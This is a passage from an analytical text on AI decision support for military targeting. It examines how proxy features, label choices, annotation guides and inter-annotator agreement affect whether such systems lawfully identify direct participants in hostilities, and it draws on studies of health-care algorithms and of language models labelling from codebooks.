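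Existing procedures usually need either classification or identification, but not both. A soldier who meets a fighter of group X does not need the fighter's name, and a patrol sent to find a named commander does not need to work out the commander's group. A system that classifies people from records needs both steps, so the errors of the two steps combine. If 90% of the people it classifies as members really are members, and it then finds the right person 95% of the time, it gets both steps right in only 85.5% of cases.

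Wolf also separates two causes of false positives that a test report may count together. The software may malfunction and flag someone who does not show the chosen features, an error engineers may be able to fix. It may also work as designed and flag a civilian who does show them. Debugging will not prevent this second error, because the fault lies with the choice of features.

Wolf's broad reading of the duty to verify covers this choice as well, and the reading has some support besides the rule's purpose. Legal commentators mostly illustrate the duty with questions of qualification, such as whether a bridge is a military objective, but some also cite the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, which the attackers mistook for a different building. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal wrote that a commander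 must collect and evaluate information about potential targets and also direct the forces to use available technical means to identify them properly.

The first precaution in choosing features is to measure how often they mislead. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a better set of features would be worth the extra time and computing. Wolf imagines a more complex set that halves the share of flagged people who are not targets. For every 1,000 people flagged, the change would spare 100 if that share was originally two in ten, but only five if it was one in 100. The same improvement could therefore be a legal duty for one system and not for another, even if the military disadvantage were the same.

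### Signs that decide the question and signs that go along with it

A feature is *legally determinative* if it is the fact that makes someone a lawful target. In Wolf's example, a force has determined that certain people are targets because they are transporting munitions for an armed group. If a system can detect that a person is doing this, the analyst can put that person in the class for the same reason the lawyers created it.

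Even the feature "transporting munitions" is only partly observable. A camera can show men loading crates onto a lorry, but an analyst has to infer from other signs that the crates hold munitions and that the lorry is working for the group. The destination can also matter, since the ICRC distinguishes a delivery to a firing position from one to a storehouse. A developer who lists this feature may have built a detector of crates, so a reviewer should check what the sensor responds to rather than rely on the feature's name.

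A *proxy feature* only correlates with the fact that determines whether a person may be attacked. An enemy soldier is a lawful target because of membership in the armed forces, and a uniform is evidence of that membership. It is very good evidence when the warring states can make all their combatants, and nobody else, wear one. Even then, the system needs other signs to identify exceptions, such as medical personnel and soldiers who are *hors de combat*. In many wars no single sign is nearly as reliable, and fighters who mix with civilians may deliberately avoid showing one.

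Developers may then combine several weak signs into what Wolf calls a *composite proxy feature*. In Wolf's illustration, a person who shows all ten signs in a set has a 90% probability of belonging to the target class. With nine, the probability may be 80% or 75%, depending on which sign is missing. Some signs count against membership. Being female, for example, might reduce the probability to 0.1%. Before developers set a threshold for how many signs should suffice, they need to establish whether the signs are separate pieces of evidence.

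Suppose a force is looking for farm buildings that an armed group uses as arms stores. A district has 1,000 farm buildings, and 10 of them are arms stores. Analysts choose three signs: lorries at night, a new lock and a guard. Each sign appears at 80% of the arms stores and 20% of the ordinary buildings. In winter the signs occur independently, so about 5 arms stores and 8 ordinary buildings show all three. At harvest, farmers with a crop to protect do all three things together, so the same 20% of ordinary buildings, 198 in total, show every sign.

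| | Arms stores with all three signs | Ordinary buildings with all three signs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 5 | 8 | 38% |
| Harvest | 5 | 198 | 2.5% |

Each sign is exactly as common at harvest as in winter, so an analyst who checked them one at a time would find no change. The composite fails because at harvest the three signs have a common cause. Signs about people can also have a common cause. A family that has fled its home may change its address, telephone and daily routes, and a program that treats these changes as three independent signs counts one displacement three times.

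### What can be observed of direct participation

Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation through the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, judges that two of the three elements of the ICRC's test, the threshold of harm and direct causation, "can be observed objectively". Vestner considers only the third, belligerent nexus, hard to identify, because it depends strongly on the person's perceived intent. The example of the man at the roadside shows why this is too optimistic about harm and causation.

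The threshold of harm concerns the harm an act is likely to cause, so an attacker who means to prevent that harm must judge it in advance. A sharp enough image might show a round metal object that looks like a mine, but not whether it is live. Some acts that meet the threshold, such as tapping the enemy command's telephones, produce nothing a camera can record.

Direct causation links an act to its result, so an observer must see a sequence of events, which a single frame can't show. Later footage might show an explosion where a man was filmed the day before, but by then he may have gone home and regained his protection. When several people divide the work, the observer must also know their plan. A lookout for an ambush and a shepherd on the same hillside look alike to anyone who doesn't know about the ambush.

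Belligerent nexus depends on purpose. The man may have laid the mine for an army patrol, or for a neighbour in a land feud with his family. The second act is a serious crime, but it does not support one party to the armed conflict against another. Vestner somewhat overstates the problem of intent, because the ICRC's test concerns objective purpose rather than private motives. Analysts can sometimes establish that purpose from an intercepted order or from knowing who uses the road. This evidence is not in the picture, so a program trained only on pictures cannot use it.

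Both kinds of data that developers commonly have are poor at showing duration. An image shows only a single moment. A record that sums up a year loses the order of events, so it cannot show whether the man is taking part now.

| Element | What somebody might observe | What a single image loses | What a yearly record loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of harm | The object going into the hole | Whether the object works | What the man carried on which night |
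| Direct causation | A patrol due on the road; a later explosion | Everything that follows the digging | Which visit, if any, led to the explosion |
| Belligerent nexus | Orders or messages; who uses the road | The party the act was meant to help or harm | The reason for each visit |
| Duration | The man setting out, digging, and returning home | Whether he is arriving or has finished | Whether he is taking part today |

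Even detailed records can mislead if the period they cover does not match what they measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a British benefits system that measured a claimant's income over a rolling month starting on the date of the claim. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in a month and would then lose benefits, even though every payment was recorded correctly. Grouping telephone contacts by month in a targeting record could similarly make two unrelated visits to a village look like one operation.

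Long records are more useful for applying the ICRC's test for membership of an armed group than for identifying single acts, because a lasting role leaves traces over many months. But these records mostly show contact. A fighter, a cook and a financier may all telephone the same commander every week, and on the ICRC's reading only the fighter has a continuous combat function.

### Whether the signs measure the concept

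Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or democracy. Jacobs and Wallach, who brought these methods to computer science, call such a thing a *construct*. Researchers *operationalise* a construct when they decide which observable properties will represent it and how. Income, for example, can represent socioeconomic status, but it would understate the status of a wealthy artist with a low income. *Construct validity* is the extent to which the resulting measurements capture the construct, and researchers have to argue for it with several kinds of evidence.

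Disputes about measurement should be kept separate from disputes about the concept. Data cannot settle whether an armed group's cook is a lawful target, because that is a legal question, but investigators can test whether regular trips to the group's camp identify its cooks. If the label's author does not record which reading of the law the label follows, a critic who objects when a cook is flagged cannot tell whether the legal reading or the measurement is wrong. Jacobs and Wallach therefore ask anyone measuring a contested construct to state which understanding of it they are using.

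A proxy is too broad if people outside the class often show it. Calls to a known commander are too broad, for example, because the commander's relatives, creditors and doctor make them too. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, warn in particular against using age, gender or race as a proxy for combatant status. Removing these fields from the data does not solve the problem, because a program can reconstruct much of the same information from the remaining fields. In measurement theory, a proxy that is too broad lacks *discriminant validity*, meaning that its scores vary with something other than the construct it is supposed to measure. A tester can check for this by listing the groups of civilians who might share a sign and counting how many of each the program flags.

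A proxy is too narrow if many members of the class do not show it. If the label exposes people to attack, a narrow proxy mainly causes the attacker to miss targets, but if the label protects people, it leads the attacker to kill people who should have been spared. A program that recognises surrender only by raised hands or a white flag will miss the surrender of a wounded soldier who can't lift either arm.

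Other proxies work only in the place or period that produced the data. Wolf describes training data in which most of the targets belong to one ethnic group and most of the civilians to another. The program may learn to treat the targets' typical appearance and dress as a sign of membership, and will then wrongly flag civilians in areas where they share the targets' ethnicity. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a threat-detection tool trained on rural data and then used in a city. The model drift that Colijn and Podar describe can have the same effect on a tool that stays in one place, if a long war changes conditions there.

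The way a force collected its data can also produce a local correlation. If it has watched one valley more closely than the next, it will have found more fighters there, and living in the valley will look like a sign of membership. Blanchard and Bruun point out that such a data set may accurately record past targeting and still perpetuate the imbalance. *Measurement as Governance in and for Responsible AI* (2021) describes a related problem in civilian employment, where a program that uses past salary to represent an employee's quality would reinforce existing pay gaps between men and women by recording them as differences in quality.

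Finally, people may change their behaviour once they learn or guess what the signs are. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. A measure becomes unreliable when the people it describes have a reason to influence it, and fighters have a very strong one. If they leave their telephones at home, a sign based on telephones will mostly pick out people who do not know about the sign or cannot do without a telephone. Frightened civilians may also start changing telephones often because they have heard that somebody is tracking them. A test set collected before these changes will not reflect them.

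A common check is to compare the program with another measure of the same construct. Measurement theorists call this a test of *convergent validity*, and it only helps if somebody has validated the other measure. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its makers define reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which counts false arrests and leaves out crimes that never led to an arrest. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS would probably agree well with other programs that use arrests, and that this agreement would hide the problem. Similarly, two intelligence databases may agree about a person only because both copied the same informant's report.

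*Predictive validity* is a more demanding check. The tester checks whether the scores predict a fact that should correlate with the construct but that the program did not use. For an arms store, that could be what soldiers found when they searched the building. Searches only help if they include buildings that the program did not flag, because otherwise nobody learns which arms stores it missed.

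### Health costs as a label for health needs

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is an American study that used such an independent fact for tens of thousands of people. It examined a commercial program that health systems use to select patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, programs of this type score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Insurance claims do not record need, so the developers trained the program to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. They left race out of the features.

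Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. They also had the patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and later costs, so they could test the scores against costs and against health separately.

The program predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 in the year and White patients $4,995. But its scores were a poor measure of health. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically put patients forward, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. This was because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include the way doctors treat Black patients, and difficulties with transport, work and childcare that make it harder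 for poorer patients to see a doctor. An accurate forecast of costs therefore understated Black patients' needs.

To estimate the effect, the team simulated a program without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

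The team then trained three new programs that differed only in the label they learned to predict. One predicted total costs, the second predicted the avoidable costs of emergencies and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. All three did reasonably well at predicting one another's outcomes, so someone using an ordinary accuracy test would have had little reason to prefer any of them. But the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group ranged from 14.1% with the total-cost label to 26.7% with the chronic-conditions label.

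Doctors made the final decisions for many patients, but they corrected little of this disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been selected at random, and 26.9% if the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions had been selected within each band of scores. This is some evidence against relying on an operator to correct for a poor label, although a doctor choosing patients for extra care and an analyst checking a target face very different pressures.

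Other researchers soon used the study to argue for changes in method. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) urges developers to model the causes behind a correlation and state their assumptions about what they cannot observe, such as access to care. Jacobs and Wallach used the case to show how tests of discriminant and predictive validity can reveal a mismatch even when a model predicts cost well.

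A targeting program can have the same fault if developers train it on the names analysts put on earlier lists. It may then predict very accurately whom analysts suspect, and so do very well in tests, even though no one knows how many of the flagged people took part in hostilities. The hospital could check its scores against blood tests, but an armed force seldom has a comparable finding about what each flagged person did. It is therefore less likely to notice the error and should put less trust in good accuracy figures.

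### Does software make the law more objective?

Vestner argues that the use of AI will make the law of targeting more objective. The law leaves much to the judgement of a "reasonable commander", whereas software needs precise parameters. States that want to use such software will have to specify how they apply each vague term. Vestner expects that, as they do so, the standard for decisions will shift from reasonableness towards statistical certainty. Allies may share their parameters, and common practice could then make the law more definite.

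For direct participation, Vestner expects forces to define in advance which scenarios or types of behaviour count, much as they do in "signature strikes", which are attacks on people whose behaviour fits a profile. The technical tool for this is the target profile, which can trigger a recommendation to use force from a decision-support system, just as it can trigger an autonomous weapon. The profile covers everyone and everything that produces a certain pattern in a sensor, so it differs from the target class, which is the people whom the law allows a force to attack.

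The argument works best for surrender. People who surrender want the enemy to notice, so they use gestures that most soldiers know, and Vestner cites trials in which researchers worked on getting machines to recognise them. The law itself requires a clear expression of the intention to surrender. A written list of such gestures could well be better than each soldier's guess, as long as using a listed gesture doesn't become the only way to qualify for protection.

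Observable signs work much less well where the law depends on purpose. When discussing wounded and sick fighters, Vestner predicts that the element of intent "will most likely either be disregarded or deduced from more objective elements". Soldiers already deduce intent from behaviour, and a program might do it more consistently. But a state that disregards intent where the law requires it is applying a different legal test.

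"Objective" can mean that a rule gives the same answer whoever applies it, or that the answer is right. Jacobs and Wallach call the first reliability and the second validity. They give the example of a New York teacher whom a scoring program rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The teacher's quality presumably changed little, so the scores were unreliable. A target profile can be reliable and still be wrong. For example, a profile that covers anyone who digs within two metres of a road after dark would give the same answer for the same footage every time, but it would also flag people repairing a water pipe there at night.

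Vestner's premise that software forces states to be precise also holds better for some kinds of software than for others. Somebody has to write down the criterion for a program with hand-written rules, but a program that learns from examples needs only labels, and annotators can supply thousands of them without agreeing on what the category means. The trained program will then apply some criterion very consistently, but no lawyer has stated that criterion, and perhaps nobody can.

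The opposing view is that this process changes the content of the law without anyone having decided to change it. This objection is stronger than an older one that Vestner reports from Human Rights Watch and others, who argued that nobody could quantify the targeting rules and that humans must therefore always make the decisions. Armed forces already use software to estimate civilian casualties, so the older objection is hard to maintain as a prediction. Vestner supports much of the objection about content, concluding that quantification will eventually transform the nature and meaning of the concepts even if the wording of the rules stays the same. Vestner also expects the new definitions to spread to attacks that involve no AI, because using one set is simpler for an organisation. Soldiers who have no sensor could then be trained to use a shortcut that was chosen to suit one.

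The hospital study shows that such a change can look ordinary. Predicting costs was a reasonable choice for the manufacturer, because the extra care was partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries used cost prediction to judge the accuracy of the ten most widely used prediction programs, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies built similar ones. The industry came to rank patients by predicted cost, although the people running the care programs still meant to find those with the greatest needs.

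Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes about values should take place openly, because the people a system affects can rarely follow them once they are expressed as mathematics. Civilians in a war zone are even less able to follow them than patients or teachers, since a force has good military reasons to keep its profiles secret. Secrecy also weakens Vestner's hope that the law will become more definite, because other states cannot agree or disagree with parameters kept inside one ministry. Vestner accepts that states may prefer to keep their flexibility.

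A force can at least require someone to decide explicitly to use each sign in place of a legal fact. Its lawyers and developers can record which fact the sign represents, why the two should occur together, where and when anyone checked whether they do, and which civilians might show the same sign. They should also list the parts of the legal test that no sign covers. For the man at the roadside, that list would include belligerent nexus and name the person who has to establish it before an attack.

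## Writing the annotation guide and handling disagreement

An annotation guide should specify what annotators record when the evidence is ambiguous, as in the film of the man digging at the roadside. The object in the hole looks like a mine but could be a pipe fitting, and the film stops before he gets home.

No armed force appears to have published a guide for labelling direct participation in hostilities (DPH). The nearest public evidence comes from codebooks for news reports of political violence, and from experiments in which people judged tweets, school meals or imaginary attacks. None of this work involved labelling DPH, and most of the annotators were not lawyers. But writing these guides required many of the same choices, and several of the projects measured how a choice changed the labels.

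### Acts, people and periods

A guide's author has to decide whether each label describes a person or an act. A civilian loses protection only "for such time as" their participation in hostilities lasts, and Saito and colleagues trace the same rule to Additional Protocol II, the 1977 treaty on civil wars. Suppose a villager makes one two-hour round trip to drive ammunition to a firing position and does nothing else for the group all year. If annotators label the person, the data will show a participant for all 8,760 hours of the year, although the villager lost protection for only two of them. Annotators can avoid this error by labeling the act and recording when it began and ended.

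The label for membership of an armed group belongs on the person, because a continuous combat function persists between fights. The label should include dates, since people join and leave.

The guide also has to make clear which label applies at each stage of an act. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PLOVER, a codebook for sorting news reports by what one political actor does to another. An activist's announcement of a hunger strike against the security forces is labelled "threaten", the strike itself is "protest", and ending it after negotiations is "yield". The three reports might share most of their words. A DPH guide would need equally clear entries for a person who has agreed to lay a mine, one who is carrying it to the road, and one who has gone home.

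When annotators label acts, one frequent fighter may appear in forty records. If a random split puts some of these in the training set and others in the test set, the program can score well on the test by recognising the fighter's house or telephone. Developers should therefore keep all the records about one person in the same set.

### Facts or conclusions

An annotator can answer factual questions, such as whether the man put an object in the ground, or give the legal conclusion that he was taking a direct part in hostilities. Factual fields are easier to update when the legal reading changes. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that the two methods can give different results even when the rule is clear.

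The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a policy for school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. An item broke a code if it had any one of three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers took 2,000 images or short texts and had 20 online workers label each item by each of two methods. Workers using the first method never saw the rule and reported only which of the three features were present. The researchers counted a violation if a worker reported any of them. Workers using the second method read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their judgement.

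The factual method produced more findings of a violation under all four codes. On average, the share of workers finding a violation differed by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Workers who judged violations also reported 11 of the 12 features less often than workers who only looked for features. The team then gave some context to another group who only looked for features, such as that the clothes were for an office or school, but their labels still differed from the direct judgements.

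The team trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgements of violation. The classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often found violations where people had not. The average loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For forum comments, switching a small model from factual labels to direct judgements improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while moving to a larger model and keeping the factual labels improved it by only 2.1%.

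Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people judging whether a rule was broken give the benefit of the doubt because a wrong finding could harm someone. A person asked only whether a dog is large has no reason to lean either way. A DPH guide with only factual fields could therefore lose this caution. An annotator who thinks the object is slightly more likely to be a mine than a pipe fitting will enter "mine", and the lawyers' rule may then turn that entry into "participating", with no record of the doubt that should have counted in the man's favour.

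The gap may be larger or smaller for DPH. The invented codes needed only one feature for a violation, whereas the ICRC's test needs three elements at once. The experimenters also avoided features that depend on a person's intent, but anyone labelling belligerent nexus has to consider purpose. They did not show that the direct judgements were correct, and they leave open which method of judging is right.

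Factual fields still look like the better basis for most systems, but annotators should record how sure they are of each entry, and lawyers should judge a sample of whole cases directly. Balagopalan and colleagues also advise users to test a model on direct judgements from the setting where it will be used. If the rule finds 60 participants in the sample and the lawyers find 40, someone can examine the cases where they disagree and decide whether the rule or the lawyers were wrong.

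### What an agreement figure measures

Suppose two lawyers independently label the same 200 cases. The cases and numbers are invented.

| | Second lawyer: protected | Second lawyer: participating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lawyer: protected | 170 | 10 | 180 |
| First lawyer: participating | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The lawyers agree on 180 cases, or 90%. But each of them calls 90% of the cases protected, so they would often agree even if they assigned their labels at random. By chance, both would say "protected" in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and "participating" in 1% (0.1 × 0.1), which gives an expected agreement of 82%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they have covered. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance:

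κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If both labels had been equally common, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha make similar corrections for larger groups of annotators.

Kappa still does not show which label the lawyers disagree about. At least one lawyer called 30 of the cases "participating", a label that would expose those people to attack, and the lawyers disagreed on 20 of the 30. If a developer used the second lawyer's answers as the reference labels, a program that copied the first lawyer perfectly would have 90% accuracy but only 50% precision on "participating". A reviewer should ask for the full table of the lawyers' answers, not only the 90% agreement and the kappa of 0.44.

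The same pattern appears in real data. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three doctoral students in political science, who are also its authors, labelled 100 texts for each of 14 published studies. In four of those tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and the students' raw agreement was above 85% but Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.45. With so few positive cases among 100 texts, changing a single label could move alpha substantially, so a force that tests its guide on a small sample should also report how uncertain the result is.

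### Guides that impose one reading and guides that record several

Low agreement may mean that annotators made mistakes or that they hold different views. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that a guide's author should decide in advance whether different views are welcome. A *prescriptive* guide sets out one view for every annotator to apply. Under a *descriptive* guide, annotators give their own views, so the labels are like survey answers. A social media company enforcing a content policy needs a prescriptive guide, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs a descriptive one. If nobody makes the choice, the labels neither record the range of views nor reflect one of them consistently.

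Röttger and colleagues illustrated the contrast by having 60 people label 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They assigned 20 people at random to each set of instructions:

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
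| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People given a short definition agreed with each other no more than people who reported their personal feelings, and the posts that divided each group did not differ systematically. Apparently the short definition left people to apply their own views. The ICRC's three-part test also fits into a short paragraph, and a guide that only reproduced it could well have the same effect.

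A force that wants a program to apply the force's reading of the law needs a prescriptive guide. If annotators then disagree, someone can check whether one of them misapplied the guide or the guide is unclear about the case. The guide also records the chosen reading, so anyone who can see it can challenge it. In 2021 a whistleblower shared 300 pages of Facebook's guidance for its moderators. Outsiders are even less likely to see a military guide, so the internal reviewer may be its only independent reader.

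A descriptive exercise can help before a coalition settles its reading of the law. If lawyers from each member state label the same cases under their own law, the results will show which kinds of people the members would treat differently. Five lawyers can reveal such a dispute, but measuring how common each view is in the profession takes many more people per case. One study of offensive language that Röttger and colleagues cite used 641 annotators for only 15 texts.

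The word "descriptive" can cause confusion. Balagopalan and colleagues use it for labels that record facts. Both of Röttger's approaches are descriptive by that definition, because the annotators assess whether a post is hateful, not whether it breaks a policy. A reviewer who hears that a data set has "descriptive labels" should ask exactly what question the annotators answered.

### Who annotates, and what they see

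An obvious response to disagreement is to hire experts. The most relevant evidence about experts in the law of war concerns the rule of proportionality rather than the rules on who may be attacked. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether legal and moral experts, military officers and lay people apply proportionality reliably. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. They read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

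The experts and officers understood the principle in the abstract, and their answers changed with the relevant factors. Lay people did worse on both. But neither the experts nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves. Israeli officers were less tolerant of civilian casualties than American ones. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the team had hoped experts could supply the number that converts military value into permitted civilian deaths, but the experts couldn't. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, concludes that this disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance.

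Lawyers would probably agree more often about direct participation in hostilities (DPH) than about proportionality. To judge proportionality, they must weigh civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit. DPH is a yes-or-no question, and the main legal interpretations already give the same answer in cases such as a driver who delivers ammunition to a firing position. Still, the study gives two reasons for caution. Experts who understand a rule equally well may apply it differently, so a force has to measure how often its lawyers agree, even if they are all well qualified. And if officers from a single army supply the labels, the data may reflect attitudes that an ally's officers do not share.

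Training annotators together can improve agreement, but it can also leave part of the rule unwritten. *When F1 Is Not Enough* describes a codebook by the political scientist Tom Hunter for statements about European summits. Annotators decide whether the speaker claims credit for the outcome, shares the credit, shifts the blame or only describes what happened. After several rounds of training and revision, Hunter's team reached an alpha of 0.78. Independent coders who applied the published codebook reached only about 0.43. This was not a controlled experiment, and the groups may have differed in other ways, but a likely explanation is that Hunter's team had developed conventions that they did not write into the codebook.

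A legal reviewer normally receives the annotation guide but not the conversations in which annotators settled the hard cases. The reviewer could give the guide to lawyers who have never met the annotation team and have them label a sample. If the lawyers agree with each other far less than the team does, the guide leaves out part of the rule the team applied, and the reviewer would be approving instructions that the annotators only partly followed.

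The guide must also specify what annotators may see. Annotators who see the whole file, including what soldiers later found in the hole, can label more accurately than those who see only the film. But under the ICRC's test they must judge what harm an act was likely to cause, and that may be hard to do fairly if they already know about an explosion. It is worse if the file shows that the force attacked the man, because annotators may treat the attack as evidence that he was a lawful target.

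A sensible guide would have annotators work independently, without seeing earlier verdicts, and record the evidence for each label. They would also mark any label that rests on information the program will not have when it is used. Otherwise a developer may attribute an error to the model when the information it needed was never in its data.

### What to do with the disputed cases

In the example of the two lawyers, the developer must still decide how to handle the 20 disputed cases. The "participating" class has 10 members if both lawyers must choose that label, and 30 if one lawyer's opinion is enough. The second rule gives the program three times as many examples of lawful targets to learn from, although the evidence and the lawyers' opinions are the same.

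Taking a majority vote requires the least effort and works well against slips, since two careful annotators can outvote one who misread a date, but it works badly when the annotators read the law differently. If two of three lawyers come from states that define membership of an armed group broadly, the labels will follow that definition even though no ministry chose it. The minority view also disappears from the record, so a later reviewer cannot tell that the annotators disagreed.

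Alternatively, a senior lawyer can decide each disputed case, give a reason and revise the guide. Annotators then have to recheck earlier cases the new rule covers. *Observational Equivalence* tests such a revision by adding clearer definitions, explicit rules for inclusion and exclusion, and guidance on mixed cases to one vague codebook. Agreement among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. They had labelled the same texts before, so familiarity may explain part of the rise. Better agreement also shows only that a rule is more reliable, not that it is valid.

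Some cases will remain open, so a guide should have an "undetermined" label for them. Annotators should say why they used it, because more intelligence may settle a case where evidence is missing, but only a legal decision can settle one where the evidence is complete and the law is unclear. Without this label, annotators have to guess, and nobody can later separate the guesses from the firm answers. Annotators may overuse the label to get through difficult files quickly, so somebody should check how often each person chooses it.

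Annotators should record doubtful cases as doubtful, not as "protected". The law presumes civilian status, but that presumption concerns the decision a commander must take on the evidence, so it should be applied in the rule that turns the data into a decision. If the data mark a known shepherd and an unidentified man in the same way, a reviewer cannot count how many cases were doubtful. *Observational Equivalence* warns that coding all unclear cases as negative can increase agreement while making the measurement less valid.

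*Observational Equivalence* also proposes reporting results as a range, because not every case has one right answer. The researcher calculates the total twice, first counting every ambiguous case as negative and then counting every one as positive. If the 20 disputed cases are the only ambiguous ones, the share of participants lies between 5% (10 of 200) and 15% (30 of 200). A range this wide may frustrate a commander who wants a single figure, but reporting 10% would mean dividing the disputed cases arbitrarily.

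Deleting the disputed cases would make the program look better than it is. *Observational Equivalence* compared 13 language models with one human coder at a time on its seven more reliable tasks. The models' average agreement with that coder was about 0.89 on texts where the other two coders agreed with each other, and 0.66 where they disagreed. A test set of only the clear texts would have shown the higher figure, although the program would later have to label disputed texts too.

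### Language models that label from a written guide

Developers can also give the guide to a language model and have it label each case. They may use its labels to train another classifier or send them straight to an operator. When the labels go straight to an operator, the written instructions replace the labelled examples used in ordinary training. Editing a sentence in the prompt, the text given to the model, can then change which people the system flags without any retraining. A reviewer therefore has to treat the prompt as part of the system and know which version is in use.

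The model may not follow the guide. Halterman and Keith (2024) point out in *Codebook LLMs* that codebooks can define the same word differently. One American project counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, while another codebook excludes them. A model may apply the everyday meaning of "protest" it has learned, whichever definition it receives. Words such as "militant" and "combatant" carry the same risk, because journalists use them without applying the ICRC's test.

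Halterman and Keith altered a codebook for political violence in Pakistan to find out what models rely on when they assign labels. They used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In one test, they replaced the label names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1". In another, they shuffled the names so that each stood beside the wrong definition. A model that followed the definitions would have labeled documents just as well after either change, but the two models they tested did worse. The models also did badly when Halterman and Keith added a rule that a category did not apply to any document mentioning an elephant, then inserted mentions of elephants into some documents.

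Other results supported the same conclusion. One model scored better with the label names alone than with names and definitions. In a separate exercise on party manifestos, it labelled a call for more education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook explicitly excluded education from that category.

On the Pakistani data, one model's F1 score rose from 0.53 to 0.82 after training on about 21,000 human-labelled examples. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high. But the score measures agreement with the annotators' labels, and the model could have learned their unwritten habits along with the rules. *When F1 Is Not Enough* found that some of those labels contradict each other about militants and civilians.

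He and colleagues tested whether a better guide would solve the problem by giving four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters the PLOVER codebook in increasing detail. With only the names of its 15 categories, the average F1 score was 0.457. Adding short definitions raised it to 0.574, and adding examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. When the models only had to separate conflict from cooperation, the extra guidance raised the score only from 0.893 to 0.914, presumably because the names were already clear enough. A test limited to broad categories could therefore miss a model's difficulty with the finer distinctions that a legal label depends on.

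He and colleagues then reversed the order of the entries in the most detailed codebook without changing their wording. This changed 21.2% of the labels in a sample of 312 texts. Accuracy barely changed, from 0.619 to 0.625, because gains in some cases offset losses in others. In a targeting system, a similar change could alter a fifth of the labels while the reported performance stayed the same.

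The experiments do not show that models ignore definitions. When He and colleagues replaced the category names with neutral labels, models given the definitions still scored between 0.52 and 0.63, while those given only worked examples scored 0.15. Scores fell below 0.2 when the team attached the category names to the wrong definitions, but parts of the prompt still used the old names, so the models received conflicting instructions. An older system scored 0.824, higher than all the prompted models. It compared each text with handwritten statements based on the codebook, then used a decision tree to decide whether an event had been promised, carried out or stopped. This is some support for giving a system separate questions and an explicit rule instead of one long guide.

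Newer models do better. *Observational Equivalence* tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both released in 2026. In the more reliable tasks, the human coders agreed with each other at 0.61 on average, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. The models disagreed with one another mostly on the texts that the coders also disagreed on. The models agreed with the coders more than a group of 165 online workers did. Clearer instructions helped most of the recent models, but two of the small ones did worse with the longer codebook.

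This is good evidence that a current model can replace a careful but untrained human annotator for many texts. It is weaker evidence that the model follows the definition, since people and models may both rely on the everyday meaning of a word. If a report calls a dead man a militant, three students and 13 models might all accept the description. Agreement among several models has the same weakness, although their disagreements help find cases for a lawyer to read.

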